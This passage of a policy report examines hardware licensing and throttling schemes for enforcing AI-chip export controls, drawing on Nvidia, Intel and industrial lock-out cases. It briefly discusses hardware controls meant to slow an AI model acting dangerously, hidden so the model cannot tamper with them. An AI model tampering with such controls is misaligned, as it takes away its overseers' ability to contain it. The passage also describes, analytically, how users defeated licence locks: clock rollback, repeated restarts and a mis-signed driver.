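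Ma and Forzani argue that software cannot get round the throttling, because the programs they tested already adapt to the available resources, which leaves little room for improvement. This is persuasive for a user who has to run one particular calculation, but less so for a smuggler's customer, who can choose which work to give the chip.

The researchers also ran six programs unrelated to language models, from scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The controls generally slowed these much less than the language-model calculations. The exception was a grid simulation called FDTD3d, which relies on the same shared memory as one of the controls.

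Ma and Forzani see this selectivity as a strength, since a control aimed at AI should leave the rest of the chip usable. But it would be a gap in export enforcement, because a diverted chip that was slow at language models could still be fast at physics simulations. The October 2023 US rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), cites weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance as reasons for the controls, and mentions supercomputing as well as AI.

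A licence designer might therefore prefer the less selective controls that the Princeton group set aside. Lowering the clock speed of the on-chip network slowed both phases considerably, and switching off computing cores slowed nearly every program the group tried.

### Combining the cuts

A chip could also apply several controls together. Ma and Forzani set each control to roughly halve the speed on its own, then tested them in pairs. If two cuts acted independently, a quarter of the original speed would remain. Most pairs left more, because once one resource is limiting the speed, a shortage of another makes less difference.

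A few pairs of cuts left less than a quarter of the chip's performance. In prefill, this happened when a smaller cache was combined with slower main memory, because a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory. In decode, it happened when the main memory had both a slower clock and a narrower data path.

The study scores each pair with this formula, in which P is performance:

score = log[(P of both cuts × P of the uncut chip) / (P of the first cut × P of the second cut)]

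Ma and Forzani say a positive score means that a pair of cuts amplifies the slowdown, but their formula gives such a pair a negative score. If each cut alone leaves 0.5 of the speed and both together leave 0.2, the score is log(0.2/(0.5 × 0.5)), which is negative. The description would be right if P stood for running time. Their explanations of the individual pairs fit the description, so the mistake is probably in the formula, not the results.

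The most useful pair for a licence scheme might be fewer cache ways and a longer cache delay, because together they slow both prefill and decode. If their effects multiplied, each phase would keep about 19% of its speed (0.20 × 0.97 for prefill and 0.97 × 0.20 for decode). Ma and Forzani do not seem to have tested this pair, because they combined only controls that could each halve the speed of the same phase.

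That is still a long way from RAND's 1%. Reaching 1% by repeatedly halving the speed would take seven independent cuts, and most of the pairs tested were not independent. A cruder option is to let the whole chip work for one millisecond in every hundred. This would lack the selectivity that Ma and Forzani wanted, but that isn't necessary once a licence has expired.

### What the controls cost

The controls would take up very little of the chip. Ma and Forzani count the extra flip-flops, small circuits that each store one bit. Their simulated chip has 40 banks of cache, and each bank needs its own copy of the control:

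- blocking cache ways takes 16 ways × 8 settings × 40 banks = 5,120 flip-flops;
- delaying requests takes (11 + 256) × 40 = 10,680, mostly to hold each waiting request;
- limiting the response rate takes (3 + 1 + 256) × 40 = 10,400, mostly to hold each waiting response;
- limiting the shared-memory ports takes none, only some additional logic.

All four together need 26,200 flip-flops. Even at a generous 30 transistors each, that is less than 800,000 transistors on a chip with about 54 billion, or 0.0015%. Petrie's 10,000 security blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100. This comparison favours the Princeton design, because its count leaves out the remaining logic and the circuit that would check a signed command. But the slowdown itself clearly needs very little hardware. One reason is that the group adapted mechanisms chip designers already know, such as an Intel feature that reserves parts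 of a processor's cache for particular programs.

The controls also act quickly. Each changes its setting in a single clock cycle, although the program's speed takes longer to settle. In prefill, it settled about 5,000 cycles after a cut to the shared-memory ports and 5,000 to 7,000 cycles after a cut to the response rate. It took about 80,000 cycles to settle after a cut to the cache, because data already in the blocked ways remained usable until the chip replaced it.

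Ma and Forzani convert the 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds at the A100's 1,410 MHz, which is wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand:

80,000 / (1.41 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.000057 seconds, or 57 microseconds.

The slip makes their design look slower than it is, though either figure is negligible compared with a month-long licence. They could not measure the settling time in decode the same way, because the delays there build up towards the end of each calculation and hardly show in the rate at which the chip carries out instructions.

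### From a misbehaving model to an expired licence

The Princeton group designed these controls to slow down an AI model that might be acting dangerously while everything else on the chip keeps running. The controls were not meant to stop smuggling. The group argues that the response should be adjustable to the degree of suspicion, because nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably. The idea of using the same circuits to enforce licences is an inference from their work, and it would require at least two changes.

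One change is to reverse the default. The simulated chip runs at full speed until something triggers the slowdown. The trigger might be a signed command, which a smuggler could block. A licensed chip would have to start slow and speed up only after accepting a valid licence. This seems fairly easy to build, though Ma and Forzani did not test it.

The other is to let the owner see the chip's current setting without being able to change it. Ma and Forzani hide the controls from all software so that an AI model cannot tamper with them. Under a licence scheme, this would leave an honest owner with a slow chip and no explanation, and much of the advantage in diagnosis would be lost.

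Such a report would also help to expose misuse. A company would know immediately if an issuer stopped its chips, but if the issuer made them 10% slower, the company might blame its own software for months. An issuer could also be more tempted to impose a mild penalty, because it looks less like an attack. Ansari treats slowing and stopping as versions of the same mechanism and applies the same objection about sovereignty to both. This is surely right for a fallback to 1% of normal speed, since a country whose AI chips ran that slowly would be about as dependent on the issuer as one whose chips had stopped.

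Ma and Forzani also assume that a human adversary with physical access cannot alter the circuits, which leaves out the main problem with smuggled chips. If one signal sets the speed for the whole chip, an attacker only has to fix that signal at "full", rather than alter 40 banks of cache. To resist this, a designer would have to protect the signal or spread the decision across the chip, as Petrie does with his blocks.

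The measurements come from a simulation, and the researchers used a real A100 only to check that they had chosen representative calculations. They estimated the effect on whole models by adding up the times of the five most important calculations. For very long calculations, they simulated only the first two billion instructions and extrapolated, which they report was accurate to within 5%.

They also assumed fairly short texts of at most 4,096 tokens. The cache delay might slow a model less on long documents. In decode, the delay slowed attention, the part of the calculation in which the model refers back to earlier text, much less than it slowed the other calculations. Attention took up only a small part of the time at these lengths, but its share grows with the length of the text.

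The language-model tests all covered inference (running a finished model), not training. Like prefill, training relies on large matrix multiplications, so a smaller cache would probably slow it in much the same way. But training also requires storing intermediate results and exchanging data with other chips, which could change the outcome. Ma and Forzani expect the general pattern to hold on newer chips, but say the exact effects and the ranking of the controls may change.

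### How slow is slow enough

If 1,000 diverted chips run at 20% of their normal speed, they do the work of 200, or of 10 if they run at 1%. This assumes that the work divides neatly between chips, which is more realistic for answering separate questions with a finished model than for a large training run. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Slowing all of them to 20% would leave the equivalent of 132,000 H100s, and slowing them to 1% would leave 6,600.

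Whether this deters a buyer depends on the alternatives. If a smuggled chip costs p and runs at a fraction f of its full speed, the buyer pays p/f for the work of one full chip. The smuggled chip becomes a bad deal once p/f is higher than a, the price of the same work from another source, such as a data centre abroad. The fallback therefore has to satisfy

f < p/a.

If the alternative costs twice as much as the smuggled chip would at full speed, any fallback below 50% is enough. If it costs five times as much, the fallback has to be below 20%, which is roughly what the best single controls in the Princeton study achieve. A buyer with no alternative might accept even 1%, but would need 100 chips to do the work of one. The buyer would also pay more for electricity. If a chip at 1% still drew a tenth of its normal power, each calculation would take ten times as much energy.

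Theft is harder to deter than smuggling because a thief has not paid for the chip. A stolen chip slowed to 20% of its normal speed could still be worth selling, even if no smuggler would pay full price for it. At 1%, it would be worth little except to a buyer who hoped to unlock it.

Past demand suggests that mild slowdowns are not enough. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites analysts' estimates that more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. The figure needs caution because Nvidia designed several such chips to comply with the export rules of the time and could sell them openly. Either way, Chinese buyers wanted the chips despite their lower performance.

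The depth of the slowdown also matters less beyond a certain point, because a diverted chip runs at full speed until its licence expires. Suppose it has 30 days of licence left and would otherwise have worked for three years:

| Speed after expiry | Work of 1,000 chips after expiry | Share of three years' work that the holder still gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 chips | 51% |
| 20% | 200 chips | 22% |
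| 5% | 50 chips | 7.6% |
| 1% | 10 chips | 3.7% |
| 0% | none | 2.7% |

Cutting the chip's speed from 20% to 1% of normal removes most of what the holder would have gained, and stopping it completely removes only one more percentage point. Shortening the remaining licence from 30 days to 7 would do more than that last step, reducing the holder's share at 1% speed to 1.6%.

By the same arithmetic, a short grace period followed by a deep slowdown seems a better way to protect honest owners than a shallow slowdown. A fallback to 20% of full speed would give the holder of a diverted chip the equivalent of 213 extra days at full speed over the three years. A week's grace at full speed, followed by a fallback to 1%, would give about 18, and an honest owner would lose nothing if the issuer's servers were down for a few days. The chip would need secure memory so that a restart did not reset the week.

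## Licence limits on hardware already sold by Nvidia and Intel

Nvidia already sells a licence system that gives users a grace period at full speed and then slows them down sharply. It applies to virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines (simulated computers on one server) share a graphics or AI chip. According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, which covers the version for AI work, a virtual machine that loses contact with its licence server runs at full speed for seven days by default, then slows down until it regains a licence. A machine that starts without a licence has 20 minutes before its computing speed drops to "an idle level".

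Two other systems have restricted hardware in different ways. In 2021 Nvidia roughly halved the speed at which some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, and in 2023 Intel began selling server processors with features that buyers could pay to unlock later. All three systems had purely commercial aims.

### How a virtual machine borrows a licence

A customer with networked virtual machines goes through these steps:

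1. The customer buys licences and assigns them to a licence server through Nvidia's licensing website.
2. An administrator creates a configuration file for that server and copies it to each virtual machine.
3. When a virtual machine starts, its driver requests a licence, and the server lends it one from the customer's pool.
4. The virtual machine has to renew the licence before the loan runs out.
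5. When it shuts down, it returns the licence to the pool.

Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* gives one day as the default length of a licence loan, which an administrator can change to anything from 10 minutes to 7 days on the customer's own virtual machine. Letting the customer control the length is good enough for a seller who mainly wants to count the licences in use at once, but the issuer of an export licence would have to set its length in the signed message.

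The licences are also not tied to a particular chip. The server identifies a virtual machine by the address of its network card, which the administrator can change. An export scheme would need something harder to change, such as the private key that Nvidia burns into every H100.

The version of the software for graphics work reduces performance in stages:

| Time since start-up without a licence | What the user loses |
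|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Nothing |
| 20 minutes to 24 hours | The display is limited to 15 frames per second, and CUDA programs run more slowly |
| After 24 hours | The display is limited to 3 frames per second, CUDA stops working, and some applications fail to start or display properly |

CUDA is Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its chips, including most AI work. Full performance returns once the virtual machine has a licence, although the user may have to restart programs opened during the slowdown.

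Nvidia's limits were stricter at first. According to an early edition of Nvidia's *GRID Licensing User Guide*, which covers two older chips, an unlicensed virtual GPU was limited to 3 frames per second and a low screen resolution from the moment it started. Nvidia was licensing virtual GPUs this way by 2016, when it published its *GRID Licensing Guide*, and still documented client licensing in November 2026, so the approach has been in commercial use for about ten years.

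The guide counts the 20 minutes from start-up, which suggests that each restart begins a new grace period. A company whose employees need their virtual desktops all day would gain little from this, but someone using a diverted AI chip could gain a lot. If a restart took five minutes, the chip could run at full speed for 20 minutes of every 25, or 80% of the time, on any work that could be split into short pieces.

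### Permission for a customer with no outside connection

A customer can use a licence server that Nvidia runs or install one in its own data centre. The customer's own server has no connection to Nvidia, so an administrator downloads a licence file from Nvidia's website and loads it by hand. For a machine with no network connection, Nvidia offers a licence file that goes directly onto that machine.

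This creates several layers of permission with very different lifetimes:

| Item | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Grace period after starting without a licence | 20 minutes |
| Licence on a virtual machine | 1 day by default in the graphics guide, 7 days at most |
| Licence file on a customer's own server | 3 years from download |
| Configuration file on a virtual machine | 12 years by default |

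The 12-year figure comes from Nvidia's instructions for a recent version of the licence system. It applies only to the configuration file, which connects a virtual machine to its server but does not give it a licence.

The three-year file matters more, because a customer with its own server could keep lending licences until the file expired. If the customer had downloaded the file a year earlier, it could continue for another two years. If the customer used Nvidia's server instead, Nvidia could stop lending licences, and the customer's virtual machines would start to slow down within about a week.

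This is a reasonable compromise for Nvidia, since the customer has already paid and may have good reasons to keep its network closed. If export enforcement worked the same way, the most isolated data centres, which an issuer can observe least, would have the longest permission to operate. Petrie's firmware design would limit the delay in enforcement by capping how many licences an owner could hold in advance.

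### How paying customers lose their licences

Nvidia's support pages are unusually good evidence of how a licence scheme fails in ordinary use, because the users in them have paid and are not trying to cheat. For example, the server refuses a licence if its clock and the virtual machine's differ by more than ten minutes, according to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*. This check is meant to stop customers from turning back a clock to make a licence last longer, but a common cause of the error is a computer that has failed to adjust for daylight saving time.

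Crashes can also use up a customer's licences. A virtual machine that loses power cannot return its licence, and Nvidia (2025) warns that the server may hold the licence for seven days before issuing it to another machine. If 15 virtual machines a day crash and are replaced, the server will be holding about 15 × 7 = 105 licences from crashed machines after a week, so a customer with only 100 licences would run out within that time.

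Nvidia's remedy is to shorten the loan, so that unused licences return to the shared pool sooner. With a one-day loan, only about 15 licences would be tied up. The proposed licences for AI chips belong to individual chips instead of a shared pool.

Nvidia's current list of known issues includes at least six in which a virtual machine fails to obtain or return a licence. They involve driver upgrades, network proxies and cloned virtual machines, among other things. The list shows that many ordinary maintenance jobs can interfere with a licence. It does not show that the system is unreliable overall, because it gives no failure rates and Nvidia has collected the entries over many software versions.

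The customer can install up to nine licence servers, with one active and the others ready to take over if it fails. This should work well against a crash or a power cut in one building, but it would not help if the licence file they all rely on expired.

In sample logs from 2018, the driver records different messages when it cannot reach the server and when the server has no licences left. A chip with a missing export licence could likewise help its owner by reporting whether the issuer had refused the request or had never answered, provided that the issuer signed its refusals. One machine in the logs retried every 12 to 18 seconds and obtained a licence 71 seconds after its first failure. If a million AI chips retried every 12 seconds after an outage, the issuer would receive about 83,000 requests a second, so a designer would probably want longer, random intervals between attempts.

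### Chips that never need the licence

Nvidia enforces these licences in software, and only for some uses. For several others, such as running ordinary office applications on a whole chip, only the contract requires the customer to have a licence. In those cases Nvidia's status command shows the product as licensed even though no server has lent it a licence. An inspector therefore could not treat that status as evidence of permission, although it is harmless for billing.

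The AI version leaves a much larger gap for smugglers, because it enforces the licence only when a customer divides or shares a chip through Nvidia's virtual GPU software. An H100 that runs programs directly does not need this licence, so the holder of a diverted chip could avoid the licence by using it that way.

To turn the system into an export control, Nvidia would have to move the check from the driver into the chip's firmware, apply it to every use of the chip, and tie each licence to one chip. It would also need to store the grace period where a restart could not reset it. Petrie's proposal includes the first three changes and has no grace period.

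### A limit on one kind of work

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining did not rely on a licence that needed renewing. In February 2021, Nvidia was about to release the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games, when cryptocurrency miners were buying such cards in large numbers. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that Nvidia would make the card less attractive to miners and sell a separate line of processors for mining.

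Miners compete by making huge numbers of guesses, and a card's hash rate is how many it makes each second. The RTX 3060's driver checked for signs of the calculation used by Ethereum, then the main cryptocurrency mined on graphics cards, and cut the hash rate if it found them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Limits RTX 3060 Hash Rate, Unveils New 'Cryptocurrency Mining Processor' Line* quoted Nvidia as saying the cut was "around 50 percent". Notebookcheck gave the limited speed as 25 million guesses a second, compared with 45 to 50 million without the limit. Games were supposed to run normally.

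Miners cared about the limit because it cut their profits. An unlimited card could earn about $5 a day, according to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. At the list price of $329, the card would pay for itself in 66 days. Halving its mining speed would halve the income but not necessarily the electricity bill, so the profit would be at most $2.50 a day and the card would take at least 132 days to pay for itself. The limit was meant to send miners to other products and did not have to make mining impossible.

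Nvidia said the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining was more than a driver change. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the limit relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware. The card also checked Nvidia's signatures, which made it hard for miners to substitute altered software.

### The driver that Nvidia signed by mistake

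The limit failed within three weeks of the card's release on 25 February, without being attacked. Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiting code. The card accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. Nvidia confirmed that the driver included code meant for internal development and withdrew it, but copies were still available to download.

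Some of the protection survived. Smith noted that the driver was for Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux, and that other checks in it still worked, including one on the card's connection to the computer. But Nvidia could not recall the copies, and the driver had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. They had not had an unrestricted version before, because every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had contained the limit.

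The same mistake would be worse in a licence scheme for AI chips, because it would unlock every diverted chip whose holder installed the faulty firmware. FlexHEG's compulsory updates would eventually stop those chips, but only if the faulty firmware still enforced the update deadline. Engineers might have switched that deadline off in firmware meant for internal development.

In May 2021, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) reported that these cards would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label, so buyers knew what they were getting. Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* explained that Nvidia did not apply the limit to cards already sold, so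 the older cards remained available to miners without it.

The new cards had a form of rollback protection. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, their start-up firmware required driver version 466.71 or later, which kept out older drivers without the limit. That minimum would not by itself have kept out the faulty March driver, 470.05, because its number is higher. The March driver might not have recognised the new cards anyway, but the case shows a weakness of relying on version numbers. To exclude a faulty release, the manufacturer has to raise the minimum above it, and every owner then has to install a newer driver.

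### Theft, ransom and full mining speed

In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and stole employee passwords and confidential technical files. It demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove the mining limit. Lapsus$ was an extortion group with some teenage members, not a state agency or a specialist laboratory.

The stolen files included two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware. Windows uses such certificates to check where a program came from. Graphics cards check their firmware with different keys, and there is no public indication that the thieves obtained those. Still, the theft shows that a manufacturer's network may be an easier target than its chips.

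Nvidia did not give in, but independent developers had already recovered part of the lost speed during 2021. In May 2022 NiceHash, which runs a marketplace for mining power, released software that it said restored full speed on nearly all the limited cards. The first of these cards had gone on sale about 14 months earlier. It is unclear whether the stolen files helped.

Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so miners had full speed on most of these cards for only about four months. The limit therefore worked better than its early failure suggested, since it slowed miners at least somewhat for most of the time that it mattered. An AI chip may be worth using for several years, so a licence check that lasted 14 months would leave the holder of a diverted chip with most of its useful life. If the method of defeating the check was software, every chip of the same model would become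 usable at once.

Petrie pointed out that the limiter also had to recognise what the card was doing, which a licence check doesn't need to do. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to licensing, but this difference wouldn't protect licensing from mistakenly signed software.

### Intel's paid activations

Intel On Demand put the licence check in the processor itself. Intel introduced it in January 2023 with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors, after developing it under the name Software Defined Silicon. A buyer received a processor that worked normally but had some extra features switched off, including larger protected areas of memory and accelerators (circuits for particular jobs such as compression and encryption).

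Activation on a Linux server works roughly like this:

1. The owner orders a feature for a particular processor.
2. The owner receives two files, a certificate containing a key and a signed activation file for the feature.
3. Software on the server writes the certificate and then the activation file into permanent memory on the processor.
4. The processor uses the key to check the activation file and, if it is valid, changes its own settings.
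5. The feature becomes available after the owner has switched the server completely off and on again.

The processor can also produce a certificate listing its current activations. Much of this resembles the licence cycle for an AI chip more closely than Nvidia's virtual GPU licences do, because the hardware checks a signed message.

A one-off activation differs from a renewable licence mainly because it adds a feature permanently. The processor needs no further messages to keep it, and the owner loses nothing if Intel's servers go down. Intel also designed a metered option that records how much a customer uses a feature, but charging for use is different from stopping a processor when permission runs out.

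It is unclear whether Intel still sells new activations. This may matter little to existing buyers, since the features they activated should keep working without Intel's help. An AI chip that relied on licence renewals would not keep working this way if its issuer stopped providing them.

### Customers, miners and smugglers

The three systems differ in almost everything that matters for export enforcement:

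| | Nvidia virtual GPUs | Nvidia mining limit | Intel On Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls permission | Nvidia, sometimes through a server that the customer runs | Nvidia, through signed drivers and firmware | Intel, through signed activation files |
| Does permission expire? | Yes, typically after one to seven days | No, the limit is fixed | No, for a one-off activation |
| What the user loses | Most performance, and eventually CUDA in the graphics version | About half the Ethereum mining speed | Only features that the user has not paid for |
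| Most likely opponent | A business avoiding fees | Miners and independent developers | A business avoiding fees |

Nvidia's virtual GPUs are good evidence that a company can issue short-term licences, renew them automatically and slow down machines that lack them, and that business customers will accept this for years. Intel's processors are good evidence that a manufacturer can build a check on signed licences into a complex commercial chip. Nobody would need to invent either part for an AI chip, though combining them would be new.

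The evidence on security is much weaker. A business that rents out virtual desktops has a contract with Nvidia, a known address and a need for software updates, so it has a lot to lose by cheating. In CNAS's terms, this is a minimally adversarial setting. Intel's customers were in a similar position, and defeating the check would have unlocked only some extra features.

Miners were more determined, since each card they unlocked earned them money every day and they did not need Nvidia's approval. Of these opponents, they most resemble the holder of a smuggled chip, and they defeated Nvidia's limit, apparently without a state's resources. The incentive is greater with AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A network as large as the one that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case could pay for a lot of research into defeating a licence check.

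Even the miners mostly worked on software, because they needed a method cheap enough to use on a $329 card. They had little reason to cut into a chip or spend months disturbing its voltage in a laboratory. The limiter's history is therefore almost no evidence of how long a licence check would withstand a physical attack by a state.

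## Remote shut-off and expired certificates in other equipment

Equipment in several other industries has stopped working because a certificate expired or because somebody locked it remotely. Its users depended on a company they could not overrule, much as users of AI chips would under the proposed renewable licences, although none of this equipment used such licences. Expired certificates accidentally disabled Oculus Rift virtual reality headsets in March 2018 and mobile data on the British network O2 that December. In 2022, somebody remotely locked farm machines that Russian troops had taken from a dealer in Ukraine. In Poland, researchers say that the manufacturer Newag programmed trains to stop after rival workshops had serviced them, which Newag denies.

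### A headset that could not download its own repair

Facebook's subsidiary Oculus used a security certificate to show computers who had made the Rift headset's software. When the certificate expired on 7 March 2018, users got an error message instead of their games. Sophos News (2018) reported that the fault hit all Rift headsets, and bit-tech's *Oculus VR apologises for certificate gaffe* (2018) reported that it hit all customers worldwide. These reports may slightly overstate how many users were affected, because the company's repair instructions, in Tom's Hardware's *How To Patch Your Oculus Rift* (2018), allowed for users whose app still opened.

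The headsets did not work for "the better part of a day", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Oculus Rifts stop working* (2018). The repair was delayed because Oculus normally sent out repairs through its automatic updater, which the expired certificate had also blocked. Users had to find a patch on the support site and install it by hand, as Game Developer's *Oculus has a fix for the mass Oculus Rift outage* (2018) explained. Oculus apologised and gave $15 of store credit to everyone who had used a Rift since the start of February.

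A licensed chip would need to be able to receive repairs after its licence had expired. Petrie's firmware design partly allows this, since a halted chip can accept a new licence. The chip would also have to accept new firmware, because a new licence would not help if the fault was in the licence check.

While they waited, some users got their headsets working by setting their computers' clocks back to before 7 March, according to Neowin's *Every Oculus Rift VR headset bricked due to expired certificate*. The holder of a diverted chip would try the same trick on any licence with an end date. A clock the owner could not change would prevent this, but it would also have taken away the Rift owners' only quick remedy.

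### Twenty-three hours without mobile data

The O2 failure lasted longer and affected far more people. At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in Ericsson software that manages phones' connections as they move around the network. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, investigated and reported in *O2 network outage* (2019) that the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as people on smaller networks that use O2's equipment. ITPro's *O2 outage* put the total at 32 million, which probably includes the smaller networks.

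O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but the team and Ericsson needed about 12 hours to find a fix. O2 then restored service in stages so that returning traffic would not overload the network. The 2G and 3G services came back by 9:30 that evening, and the last of the 4G service at 3:12 the next morning. Nearly half the outage came after the engineers had found the fix. An issuer of chip licences could face a similar delay if a million chips all requested renewal as soon as its servers came back.

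O2 had little chance of preventing the failure. Ericsson had written the certificate permanently into the software, and nobody had told O2 of the risk. Ofcom found that O2's tests were robust but not designed to catch such an error, and concluded that O2 had not broken its obligations. Ofcom now asks all British providers how they manage expiring certificates.

Other companies had the same fault at the same time. Ericsson said it affected a limited number of its customers, in several countries, who used two versions of the software. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reports that these customers included SoftBank in Japan, and that in Britain the outage also disrupted London's transport timetables and some hospital trusts.

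Chip licences would normally expire on different days, whereas a certificate copied into every machine expires everywhere at once. But a licence scheme would probably use such certificates too, for instance to prove the identity of the issuer's servers. FlexHEG's compulsory firmware updates could also cause simultaneous failures if every chip with the same firmware had the same deadline.

### The stolen harvesters

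The case from Ukraine is the closest parallel to remotely disabling a diverted chip. In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the city of Melitopol emptied a farm equipment dealership of 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by Fylyppov and Lister for CNN, reported that some of the machines were tracked by their own GPS as they travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

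CNN's account of the lock came from one contact in Melitopol, whom it did not name for safety reasons. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) gives it some support. The dealer had posted about the thefts on Facebook, and Väderstad, the Swedish manufacturer of some of the machines, commented that they had been remotely locked. The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled* (2022) noted that the reports did not identify who had locked the machines. It is also unclear how many of the 27 were locked, since some went only as far as a nearby village.

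The lock worked in unusually easy conditions. The dealer knew about the theft immediately, and there was no doubt about who owned the machines. At least some of them were still transmitting their position, so they could presumably also receive a command. The thieves do not seem to have expected a lock. A chip smuggler who had read about this case would expect one and keep the hardware disconnected, so only the failure to renew its licence could stop it.

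The harvesters also kept some of their value. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the thieves could make some money from spare parts even if this failed. The value of spare parts would matter less for export control, which aims to deny a buyer the use of the chips and does not need to get them back.

### The trains that would not start

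Critics of John Deere, whose machines the Melitopol dealer sold, argue that a manufacturer able to stop a stolen tractor could stop any other tractor too. Researchers accuse Newag of doing something similar with trains. Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional operator in south-west Poland, had bought eleven of Newag's Impuls trains. After about a million kilometres the trains needed a major overhaul, and SPS, an independent workshop, won the contract, for which Newag had also bid. SPS took the first train apart and put it back together in 2022, but it would not start, and the same thing then happened with a second train.

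According to Redford, Q3K and MrTick, in *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, the train's computer reported that everything was ready, and the brakes came off, but the train did not move. SPS faced a contractual penalty of more than 2 million złoty (about €500,000), according to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*. SPS searched the internet for "Polish hackers" and hired Redford, Q3K and MrTick, who worked with a group called Dragon Sector. They got the first train moving in August.

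The researchers say that the trains' software contained several conditions for locking up. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* describes one that applied when a train stood idle for 21 days and another that applied when its GPS position was at an independent repair yard. A third depended on the date. Woźniak's *Newag admits* reports that one train locked itself on 21 November and 21 December each year and released itself at the start of the next month. An independent workshop had been due to service that train in November 2021. Poland's national computer emergency team judged the researchers' analysis trustworthy.

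Newag rejects all this in *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is the Polish railway safe?"), saying it never built in anything to cause breakdowns or prevent competitors from servicing its trains. It blames interference by people without the right skills or a software licence, and says it had no motive because maintenance is only about 5% of its business. It had earlier suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software, but Woźniak found that Newag's own lawsuit states that Dragon Sector's experts installed no modified software. This makes it hard to blame those experts for the locks, but it does not by itself show who wrote the code.

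No court appears to have settled that question. 38C3's *We've not been trained for this* (2024), the researchers' summary of a later talk, counts six official investigations, two of them criminal. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* confirms one, an audit of a contract for 17 Newag trains that began in March 2024. Newag is suing SPS and the researchers for more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk. Both cases were still open in March 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026).

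If the researchers are right, the case shows that whoever controls a machine's software could abuse that control for a long time without anyone noticing. A hidden condition in the firmware can take effect without a message from outside, so an auditor who checked only the issuer's list of refused licences would miss it. The abuse could also be profitable. The researchers say operators told members of parliament that they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, and that Newag did it in ten minutes.

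The owner of an AI chip would find it much harder to do what SPS did. Dragon Sector could copy and study the trains' software, and in most cases it unlocked a train by changing a few stored settings. It left the date-controlled train locked because changing the software itself would have required recertifying the train. A well-designed licence check would keep its settings in memory that the owner cannot alter, and its firmware might be encrypted. The protection that stops smugglers would also leave an honest owner dependent on the manufacturer to find out why a chip had locked and to unlock it.

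### Choosing the length of a licence

The extra time a longer licence gives honest owners and thieves depends partly on how often owners renew. Suppose a licence lasts T days, the owner renews it every i days, and each new licence replaces the rest of the old one. Just before a renewal, the chip has T − i days left, which is the longest outage that every compliant chip is sure to survive. Just after a renewal, it has T days left, so a thief who takes it then can use it for T days if the issuer refuses all further renewals.

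An owner who renews a 14-day licence at half-life, after seven days, therefore survives any outage shorter than seven days. A chip stolen just after renewal runs for 14 days, plus the length of any spare licences that the thief took with it. With no spares, and renewal always at half-life, the figures for three lengths are:

| Licence length | Issuer outage that every chip survives | Longest use after a theft | Average use after a theft |
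|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | up to 12 hours | 1 day | 18 hours |
| 14 days | up to 7 days | 14 days | 10.5 days |
| 90 days | up to 45 days | 90 days | 67.5 days |

The averages assume that the theft is equally likely at any point between renewals. All the figures also assume that each new licence replaces the old one. If the chip instead added the new allowance to the old one, as each block does in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a renewal with seven days left would give the chip 21 days.

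If a failure like O2's took an issuer down for 23 hours, chips on one-day licences would begin to stop after 12 hours, and about 92% of them would have stopped by the end. No chips on 14-day licences would stop. With 90-day licences, the issuer could be down for a month and a half before any chips stopped, but a thief could keep using stolen chips for up to three months.

The benefit of a very short licence also depends on how quickly the issuer learns of a theft. If that takes 60 days and the thief keeps passing on renewal requests until then, the chip can run for up to 60 days plus the length of the licence. That is 61 days with a one-day licence, 74 with a 14-day licence and 150 with a 90-day licence. Shortening the licence from 90 days to 14 therefore halves the thief's time, but shortening it further to one day cuts the remaining time by less than a fifth and makes honest owners far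 more vulnerable. Two weeks looks like a reasonable compromise unless the issuer can detect missing chips within days.

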